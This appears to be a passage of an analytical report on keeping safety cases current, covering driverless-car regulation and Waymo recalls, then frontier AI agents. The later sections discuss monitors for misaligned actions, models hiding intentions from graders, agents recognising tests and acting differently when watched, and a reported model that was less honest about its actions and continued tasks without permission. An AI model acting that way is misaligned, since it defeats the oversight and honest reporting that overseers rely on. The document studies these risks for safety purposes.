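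A driving policy trained on drives generated by a world model can retain that model's errors even though it no longer uses the model. For example, it may have learned from a faulty world model that pedestrians always step back. Correcting the world model does not correct the policy, so the developers would have to retrain and retest the policy too.

When developers use the world model only for testing, an update can make two releases look different for the wrong reason. Suppose the failure rates in generated tests are:

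| | Old world model | Updated world model |
|---|---|---|
| Old driving policy | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| New driving policy | not tested | 2.0% |

In the updated world model, the new policy fails more often than the old one, even though comparing the failure rates of 3.0% and 2.0% suggests that it is safer. Developers should therefore run both policies in the same version of the world model, and repeat the paired physical tests to check how well the updated model predicts real failures.

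### Approving changes before they are made

Regulators of medical devices face a similar problem, because requiring a new application for every retrained model could delay improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again.

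The agency published final guidance in December 2024, which Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes as particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The current version, from August 2025, is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, which covers the 2024 version: a description of the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

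A hypothetical plan for software that finds lung tumours might allow retraining on new scans from the same type of scanner. Each version would have to find at least 94% of tumours in 2,000 unseen scans, and at least 90% in each of four patient groups. The plan would not allow the release of a version that found 96% overall but only 87% in one group. It also would not cover a version for a different type of scanner.

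This advance approval does not cover changes outside the plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the current guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new application. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, says that FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable duties. The guidance applies to medical devices, and vehicles have their own approval rules.

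Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that their certificates could support such plans, because the FDA allows planned updates only if manufacturers can show in advance that those updates are safe. This reading of the FDA's requirement seems too strict. A plan includes a method for validating changes, so a manufacturer can test each new version after retraining. The FDA's advance approval covers the range of changes and the method for checking them.

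The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also issued guidance on change control plans for software, according to a blog post by the insurer Medmarc, *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

Generative AI may be harder to fit into such a plan. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper raises the possibility of continuous adjustment after deployment. The paper also considers whether manufacturers should monitor both their own model and the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a device is built. If another company can change the foundation model, a manufacturer may have to reassess its device after an update it did not plan. The discussion paper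 sets no new requirements, and the FDA is accepting comments until 19 October 2026.

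## Regulation and recalls of driverless cars

The FDA lets medical device makers agree on future changes with the agency in advance. Vehicle regulators focus more on what manufacturers do once their cars are in service. In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval before it sells a driverless car and must then monitor how the car performs. In the United States, no federal agency approves the driving software beforehand, so the main legal control is the manufacturer's duty to report and fix defects.

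### The United Nations rules of 2026

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two parallel texts because countries belong to two different agreements on vehicle regulation.

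UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). EU law incorporates such regulations into its own approval system (European Commission, 2025). The other text is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country has to introduce through its own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The United States supported the new rules, but they do not yet bind American operators.

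Under the rules, a manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding who may accept a risk and learning from incidents. According to UN News (2026), auditors must check this system, which must cover the product's whole life. Virtual test tools must also meet credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises the technical regulation, adds requirements for virtual, track and real-road testing, a comprehensive safety case, and monitoring and reporting after deployment.

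A company could hold every required meeting and pass an audit of its procedures while still running software that misreads traffic cones. The safety case and the monitoring are supposed to catch such faults.

Sidley describes the approach as "safety assurance", as opposed to a list of explicit performance limits. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January draft instead set a general standard that the system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This is more demanding than the average human record that BMW's framework uses, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. But the manufacturer proposes most of the numbers, and the approval authority judges whether they are strict enough.

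The first global rules for self-driving cars require a manufacturer to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and to keep monitoring its performance. The manufacturer probably also has to revise its safety case when the monitoring contradicts it, since it could hardly keep relying on the old version. There is no experience of this yet. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

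Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and it also requires a safety management system and in-service reporting. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and statutory inspectors can investigate incidents. The government has been aiming to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

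| | What the company must keep up to date | What prompts action | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety management system, safety case, monitoring | Results from service | Approval authority |
| UK Act | Compliance with the authorisation | Incidents or breaches | Government and inspectors |
| US federal law | Defect reports, but no safety case | The company learns of a safety defect | Federal regulator, mostly afterwards |
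| California | Permits and the conditions attached to them | A wider ODD or unsafe driving | State regulators |

In the United States, California comes closest to supervising a safety case, because its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the ODD. When the DMV widened the ODD of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in November 2025, Waymo asked the state's Public Utilities Commission in *Advice Letter 0004* to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area. On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted rules that let it restrict part of a driverless service, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). It used that power against Waymo in November.

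### What an American recall means

US law requires a manufacturer that learns of a safety defect to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, even if the manufacturer has already fixed the defect. The date of a recall therefore may not indicate when engineers learned of the problem.

NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes a recall from 2025. Waymo's cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least seven times between 2022 and 2024. NHTSA asked about the crashes in May 2024, and Waymo told the agency that it had already identified the weakness and was working on updates. The whole fleet had the new software by late December 2024, but the recall came months later.

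Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it can update them over the air without asking an owner to visit a garage. Every car in a recall may have the same defect, because they all run the same software. In both of its main 2026 filings, Waymo reported that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

A recall filing contains a description of the defect, a chronology and a remedy, but not the safety case. Neither Waymo nor its competitor Zoox has published its full safety case, so outsiders can only infer which assumption failed and whether anyone rewrote the argument.

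### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away.

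The car's perception worked at least well enough to detect possibly impassable water. But it appears to have been wrong to assume that slowing down was an adequate response on a faster road. In a safety case that measured only how reliably the car detects floods, this encounter could have counted as a success.

The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The filing identifies the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". The conditions in which a car may drive therefore count as part of the product, so changing them can remedy a defect without changing the driving software.

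In the risk sum, the restriction reduced P(s), the chance of meeting a flood, but left P(harm | s) unchanged, so the cars would handle any flood they still met no better than before. The protection also depends on accurate forecasts and maps. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May, after every car had received the interim remedy, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets. Either these were slower streets that the restriction was never meant to cover, which would mean Waymo had drawn the boundary too narrowly, or the controls had failed.

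Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended report. The filing also does not include the number of floods the cars had encountered and handled safely.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's next recall began with two different failures. The amended filing of 2 July, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives the sequence:

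| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until operational fixes are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
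| 8 June | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Software updates begin |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 29 June | The last driverless vehicles receive the update |

The assumption that failed in Phoenix was probably that a car would detect a closed ramp, or that the operator would know about planned roadworks and route cars around them. Waymo's first response included better awareness of closures, which would help with scheduled roadworks but much less with a car that detects a row of cones and drives between them.

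In the same filing, Waymo said the Bay Area cars had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. If a car did not recognise the zone, the claim about perception was false, but if it recognised the zone and gave another hazard priority, the claim about planning was false, and more training images of cones would not help. To address both mistakes, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to assist a car that has entered a zone.

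The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Its first version, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in outline.

Five of the six Phoenix events happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars running identical software can each make the same mistake at the same cones, so engineers who treated the events as independent would misjudge how often new problems arise. The number of separate closures and the number the fleet passed correctly would be more useful, but the filing contains neither. It also contains no test results to show that nine days between the first update and the first return to freeways were enough.

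### The freeway ban and the paired recalls

The failures recurred in the autumn. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November. Its spokesman confirmed the date in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, though most of the press reported the restriction only on 17 November.

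The order bars Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. According to CBS News, the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the new incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets. It continued driverless service on ordinary streets and said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

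Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The filings cover 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less authoritative source.

*The closed-lanes recall* concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. AutoSpies reports eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved an injury or collision. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on the remedy.

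The failed assumption seems to be that the June update had solved the problem, or that it would also work for the closures the cars met later. If AutoSpies' list is complete, the cars had no incidents of this type for about 14 weeks after returning to freeways, then had 11 in less than six weeks. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, even allowing for several cars making the same mistake. The fleet might have driven more on freeways or met different roadworks, or a later software release might have undone part of the remedy. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that Waymo expanded its service area in California in August. The three explanations call for different repairs, and Waymo has not said publicly which is right.

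*The manual traffic control recall* followed a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. An officer signalled to the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. The car apparently treated the signal as valid only while it could see the officer. A test in which the officer stays in view would not reveal this weakness.

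Waymo began sending out a corrective software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, before the recall. Press reports mention no interim restriction in the four months between the collision and the first updates. They also do not explain how the new software determines that an officer's instruction has expired.

### "Edge cases" and how often they occur

NHTSA (2026) wrote to every developer of driverless cars on 8 July about emergency scenes. The agency had documented cars that drove into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that these scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to deal with them a "functional insufficiency", a term also used in ISO 21448.

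The letter gives reason to doubt the frequencies in a safety case, because a situation that is rare for one driver can be routine for a fleet. Waymo says it serves more than half a million trips a week, so a scene that occurs on one trip in 100,000 would come up about five times a week. Severity matters as well. A car that blocks an ambulance may harm a patient by delaying care, and a risk calculation that counts only the car's own collisions would omit that harm.

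Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 105 vehicles over heavy smoke. Smoke is also one of the conditions in NHTSA's letter.

In its letter, NHTSA asked developers to prioritise the problem but set no pass mark. It arranged to meet them by the end of July. In *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA says it has begun work on national competency standards and on its first major safety guidance for these developers since 2017. Until it finishes them, each company decides how many emergency scenes its cars must handle correctly before release.

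### Waymo's published approach

Waymo described its method for making a safety case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Separate arguments cover hazards from the design of the vehicle and its systems, from how it drives, and from running the service. Waymo treats the decision to deploy as a prediction that later experience must confirm, which is the idea behind a dynamic safety case.

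The recall filings give a rare view of who acts on that experience. The Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict operations within a day. The Safety Board decides on recalls and can ask for more data first, as it did on 1 June about construction zones. This process resembles the cycle of monitoring, analysis and response that safety researchers recommend. But the published method and the filings do not include the indicators Waymo uses, the thresholds it set for entering a closed lane, or the changes it made to the argument after June.

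### Did the company find the gaps, or did the public?

Waymo calls the November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. There is a good case for this view. The company restricted service on the day of the San Antonio flood and the day after the Bay Area incursions. It says it notified regulators of the construction-zone problem itself, and it later took its cars off freeways in states that had not ordered it to. None of the closed-lane incidents involved an injury, so an operator that waited for one would have had no reason to act. There were no crashes either, so NHTSA's crash-reporting order would not have brought the incidents to light.

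People outside Waymo brought other gaps to public attention. NHTSA opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses after a media report of a single incident. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told reporters in May that his car had sped through a construction zone with police chasing it. Video of the car on Interstate 280 spread widely online before the DMV announced its order. Outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo had missed these events in its own data. Companies rarely publish the problems they find and fix themselves, while a video of a robotaxi dodging police cars can reach a large audience. The public record therefore probably makes internal monitoring look worse than it is.

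Whether the remedies worked is a fairer test because it does not depend on who noticed the problem first, but the record is poor. The restrictions and fixes introduced after Phoenix did not prevent the Bay Area incursions, and the June software did not prevent those of the autumn. The school-bus remedy seems to have failed too. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars which had stopped for a bus could set off again while its lights were still flashing, and that all affected cars had received new software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed, and Reuters reported in The Straits Times that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

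Ratiu and colleagues propose a check for breaches that continue after the response should have ended them. This check would have flagged both problems, and Waymo may well have one like it. Waymo's quick restrictions suggest that it detects incidents and reacts to them well, but it has overestimated how well a repair would work at least once and probably twice.

Waymo claims 92% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers, and an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that its crash rate per million miles is falling. Both figures are averages over mostly ordinary driving, and the fleet rarely encounters road workers, so the averages could hide a weakness near them.

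The DMV will lift the freeway restriction once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. It has not published a numerical threshold. If it wanted 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures it meets, the 3/p rule would require about 3,000 closures without an error, and many cars passing the same cones would count as little more than one closure. Test drives with a specialist at the wheel can supply such encounters safely. But whenever the specialist takes over early, engineers have to work out what the car would have done next, which will probably require a simulator.

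## General-purpose AI agents and explicit world models

Some AI agents act only through software, by writing and running code, using websites and sending messages from real accounts. Like car makers, their developers have to keep safety cases up to date as their systems change, and much of their evidence comes from artificial test environments. But the changes come faster, because developers may replace the underlying language model every few months. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, published later that year, Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues asked how to keep such an explanation up to date.

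### A machine-checkable case for cyber risk

Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues borrow two tools from automated driving to build a management system that flags outdated claims. The first is the checkable safety argument, which links each claim to the test result or design document behind it, so that software can detect when the two no longer match. The second is the safety performance indicator (SPI), which ties a claim to a threshold on a measured value. People still decide how to repair the argument, so *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes the revision as semi-automated.

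The worked example is about cyberattacks and builds on a template by Goemans and colleagues for an *inability argument*. In this kind of argument, the developer claims that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary skills. To support the claim, the developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails them.

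Suppose the safety case allows a model to solve at most 10% of the test tasks, and it solves 4% before release. Six months later, testers give the same model better tools and it solves 12%. The indicator is now above its threshold, so the software marks the inability claim as unsupported, although nobody has retrained the model and the testers have only discovered a skill it already had.

A car operator might respond to a breach by lowering the speed limit and keep most of the argument. A breach of this kind can remove the argument altogether, because an inability argument depends on the model lacking the skill. The developer then has to make a control argument, that the model could cause serious harm but restrictions prevent it. The indicators also have to change, from how many tasks the model solves to how often the restrictions fail. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page already attributes "critical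 cybersecurity capabilities" to GPT-6 Astra, so a plain inability argument would not work for that model.

### Arguing that an update is safe

*A Structured Approach* offers a reusable outline, the *continuous-evolution pattern*, for any change to a system, such as retraining, fresh data or a new tool. The top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after the update. It has four supports:

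| Part of the argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Change control | The update followed a formal procedure, with controls for rollback |
| Comparison | Safety benchmarks show no statistically significant deterioration from the previous version or another system |
| Indicators | SPIs stay within bounds that the developer declared beforehand |
| Governance | An audit trail records the new validation and the approval |

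The comparison is the weakest part, because a small test can miss a deterioration. If the old version fails 2 of 100 safety tests and the new one fails 6, the failure rate may have tripled, but the difference is not statistically significant. Running fewer tests would make it even easier to pass. It would be safer to set the largest acceptable deterioration in advance and require the developer to show, with a given confidence, that the update stays within it. *A Structured Approach* recommends this for comparing an AI system with human workers.

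Comparing each version only with the last one also allows a slow decline. If each of ten releases had a failure rate half a percentage point higher than the one before, the rate would rise from 2% to 7%, even if every step looked acceptable. A comparison with the first approved version would reveal this.

Comparing a new version with its predecessor can still stop a bad release, because showing that a version is worse takes much less evidence than showing that it is safe. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment (how well a model does what people want from it). According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, the model was less honest about what it had done and continued tasks without asking for permission.

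The only case study in *A Structured Approach* did not test the pattern for updates. It concerned a government system in which the language model GPT-4o replaced one of two people who score tenders. Across 200 synthetic tenders, the scores of a person and the model were inconsistent in 2.8% of reviews, compared with 3.0% for two people and a limit of 5%. *A Structured Approach* concludes that the system is safe to adopt. But if those percentages are shares of the 200 tenders, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.8% figure extends to about 6%, which is over the limit. The government also does not control GPT-4o, which the supplier can change without notice.

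According to the paper, live indicators for frontier models would require data pipelines that developers and reviewers agree to trust, and nobody has standardised the tests that supply most of the evidence. Language models can draft parts of a safety case, but people have to check the drafts' accuracy and sources.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

Most safety cases concern a system about to enter service. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should also need structured safety documentation during training, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a "north star", because each new level of capability makes it harder to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear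 power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, under which developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, harden the isolated environments in which agents practise, and store unalterable records of the agents' actions. A live monitor should look for misaligned actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, with thresholds that block further progress. The automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions from the monitors.

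Training changes the model continuously, so parts of such a case would expire during the run. A result on test recognition holds for only one checkpoint, a saved version of the model, because the next may recognise far more tests. The claim that the environment contains the model has the same limitation. OpenAI suggests attacking the environment with checkpoints from frontier runs, but a failed attack by an early checkpoint is weak evidence about a later, more capable one. The monitor's measured detection rate could also fall if the model's reasoning becomes harder to read. The arrangements for storing records could stay the same until the infrastructure changes.

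Choosing the monitor's threshold means trading missed detections against false alarms. Suppose a run contains a million actions, of which 100 are misaligned. A monitor that flags 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Nobody could pause the run for every alarm, so the developer would need a second check before pausing, which could also make mistakes.

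The September guidelines do not cover deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As access widens, it relies more on alignment and system-level controls.

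### Who judges the case

The same company builds the model, writes the safety argument and decides whether that argument is good enough. To add an outside view, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI describes their work as "complementing our safety cases".

Apollo's part resembles a fragment of a safety case. Six people will spend four months on four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

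- Training did not encourage it.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a log with no attempts is weak evidence if monitors miss many of them. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

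Government institutes have been more cautious. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the British AI Security Institute agrees that risks now emerge while developers are still building a model. It wants to help establish best practice that could later inform technical standards, but says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027.

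At the end of November, OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers show that their safeguards are sufficient. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to using safety cases to slow AI progress. Under the scheme he describes, a company must convince outside auditors before it deploys a model, and must halt development if it fails. He argues, among other things, that this acts too late and ignores other dangers, such as the theft of a company's discoveries. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this objection because they apply during training, but a safety case for one model still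 does not cover stolen research.

Westover's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under strong pressure to approve, and he expects them to end up approving companies that carry on as before. Carmakers can at least compare their systems with human crash rates, but there is no such baseline for an agent that might evade its developers, and a single failure could matter more than any average.

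### The test environment as a simulated world

For an agent that acts through software, the test environment takes the place of the driving simulator. It might contain files, a copy of a company's network and invented e-mail accounts. It can be far more accurate than a driving simulator in one respect, because it can run the same programs the agent will use once deployed. But a reality gap remains, and it can come from the tasks, the tools or the agent itself.

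Tasks in a test are often short and have a clear end. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, an Anthropic paper of 13 November argues that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Suppose a model wrongly complies with 1% of harmful requests. If each attempt were independent, a user who tried 50 phrasings of a request would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the test report would show a 99% refusal rate.

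Longer tasks also create new opportunities for failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. This is the outer loop of a dynamic safety case, with field data coming from employees' use of the model.

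*Tools* differ because developers deliberately limit them. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and in 2026 some evaluations that developers had assumed to be isolated reached real organisations. Stronger isolation protects outsiders during the test but makes the test less like the agent's real work. For example, an agent may behave well with a mock payment system without ever having handled real money. If the developer later removes a restriction, the earlier results no longer apply to the system in use.

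An agent may change its behaviour because it detects that it is being tested. A language model can detect that a company's files look invented or that a task seems designed to tempt it, whereas a car's braking software does not usually detect that a pedestrian is artificial and brake more carefully as a result.

Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and oversteps its permissions in 0.1% of those, but does so in 2% of the tests it takes for real work. The average over all tests is

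0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%

If the model treats all its actual work as real, the rate in service will be 2%, about four times as high. Developers could calculate the rate from only the tests the model didn't recognise, but they would first need to know which tests those were. The model's written reasoning may show this, but the model could also recognise a test without writing that it has. The unrecognised tests may also be easier or harder than the rest.

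Tests can also overstate the risk, since an agent that takes a task to be an exercise may act more recklessly than it would in real use. OpenAI has studied the gap between agents' behaviour in tests and in production, and how that gap relates to what the models believe a test is for. A safety case would need paired tests, like those for simulated and physical cars.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Testing cannot establish what an agent will do in situations that nobody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) therefore proposes replacing much of the testing with proof. The approach has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative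 to the world model.

The world model here does the work of the environment assumptions in an ordinary safety case, but in a form precise enough to calculate with. It could be a learned black box, though a model that people can read and check gives a more valuable guarantee. If M is the world model and π is the AI system's policy, the proof might establish

P_M(π violates the specification) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number such as one in a million. The subscript M matters, because the probability is the one that the model assigns.

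For example, an agent may have to fill a 100-litre tank without letting it overflow. In the world model, water flows in at up to 10 litres a minute and the valve takes half a minute to close. If the agent starts to close the valve at 90 litres, at most 5 more litres will enter, which proves that the level cannot exceed 95 litres in the model. But if the real flow can reach 25 litres a minute, up to 12.5 more litres can enter and the tank can overflow. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes a maximum flow rate that is too low for the real tank.

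Let ε be the bound on risk proved in the model, and let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any outcome while the agent is running. The real risk is then at most ε + D. If ε is one in a million but D might be one in a thousand, the guarantee is only about one in a thousand, and improving it requires work on the model because a stronger proof would hardly help.

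### Protection against a wrong model

*Bounded uncertainty* replaces a single world model with a range of them and requires the proof to hold for every one. If the flow could be anything up to 24 litres a minute, closing the valve at 90 litres is no longer safe, since the level could reach 102. Closing it at 85 keeps the level at or below 97. The wider range makes the guarantee hold for more possible flows, but the tank holds less water. If the range is wide enough, the only provably safe policy may be to do nothing.

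*Monitoring* checks during operation whether conditions are still within the range. A flow meter could trigger an alarm above 24 litres a minute. The system then needs a *conservative fallback*, such as closing the valve at once, which must start early enough to work. If the flow suddenly jumps to 40 litres a minute when the tank holds 84 litres, another 20 litres will enter before the valve closes, and the tank will overflow even if the alarm works perfectly.

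Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for cars, drones and robots. A learned controller normally runs the system under a monitor, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the monitor detects a violation. Each part of the system should also pass on its uncertainty, and report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that later steps do not treat a guess as a fact. Zheng and colleagues treat the symbolic world model as a boundary for checking that is itself open to question. The fallback must still be safe in the situation at hand. A delivery robot can usually stop, but an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may do harm by stopping.

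### Can anyone model people and society?

The critics' main objection is that the worst harms from AI would come about through people, living things and institutions, which nobody can describe accurately enough for a proof. Andrew Dickson argues this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and adds that even a correct model would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can collect. For example, if an agent writes messages to the public and must meet a specification that no message may lead to serious harm, the world model would have to predict how millions of readers will react, including those who change their behaviour because they know an AI wrote the message. Putting bounds on the uncertainty would not make the proof possible, because realistic bounds would include nearly every human reaction.

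Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, finds related difficulties in ordinary safety engineering. Engineers first draw a boundary around the system, usually enclosing the parts the designer controls, and then define the ODD outside it. If the boundary is too small, nobody addresses some risks, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for risks beyond their control. Long argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. Even the boundary is hard to draw for an agent that can write new programs and give work to other agents, because it is not obvious whether those programs and agents belong to the system or to its environment.

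Supporters reply that the model need not describe all of society. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) defends guarantees that hold for a particular use under stated assumptions. A developer can often choose a specification that avoids the parts of the world that are hard to model. To prove that an agent sends messages only to addresses on an approved list, the verifier needs a model of the mail software but not of human psychology. *A Structured Approach* gives a similar example of deductive reasoning, in which a system cannot send out sensitive data because it has no external network access.

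This reply works for narrow tasks but gives up some of the original ambition. The approved list limits who can receive messages, but those messages could still be harmful. The network example also assumes that no access exists, which somebody has to verify on the actual machines. A developer would still need tests, monitoring and human judgement for whatever the specification does not cover, so the proof becomes one piece of evidence in a safety case.

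The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed, in 2024 to try to build such systems. The plan was for AI to help experts write world models and search for proofs. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only where a proof covered the action, and would switch to a backup controller if observations departed from the model. ARIA aimed at uses such as managing energy networks, where engineers already have good equations and decades of measurements. Success there would support Ammann's reply about well-defined tasks, but would be weak evidence about an agent whose work is to advise, persuade or hire people.
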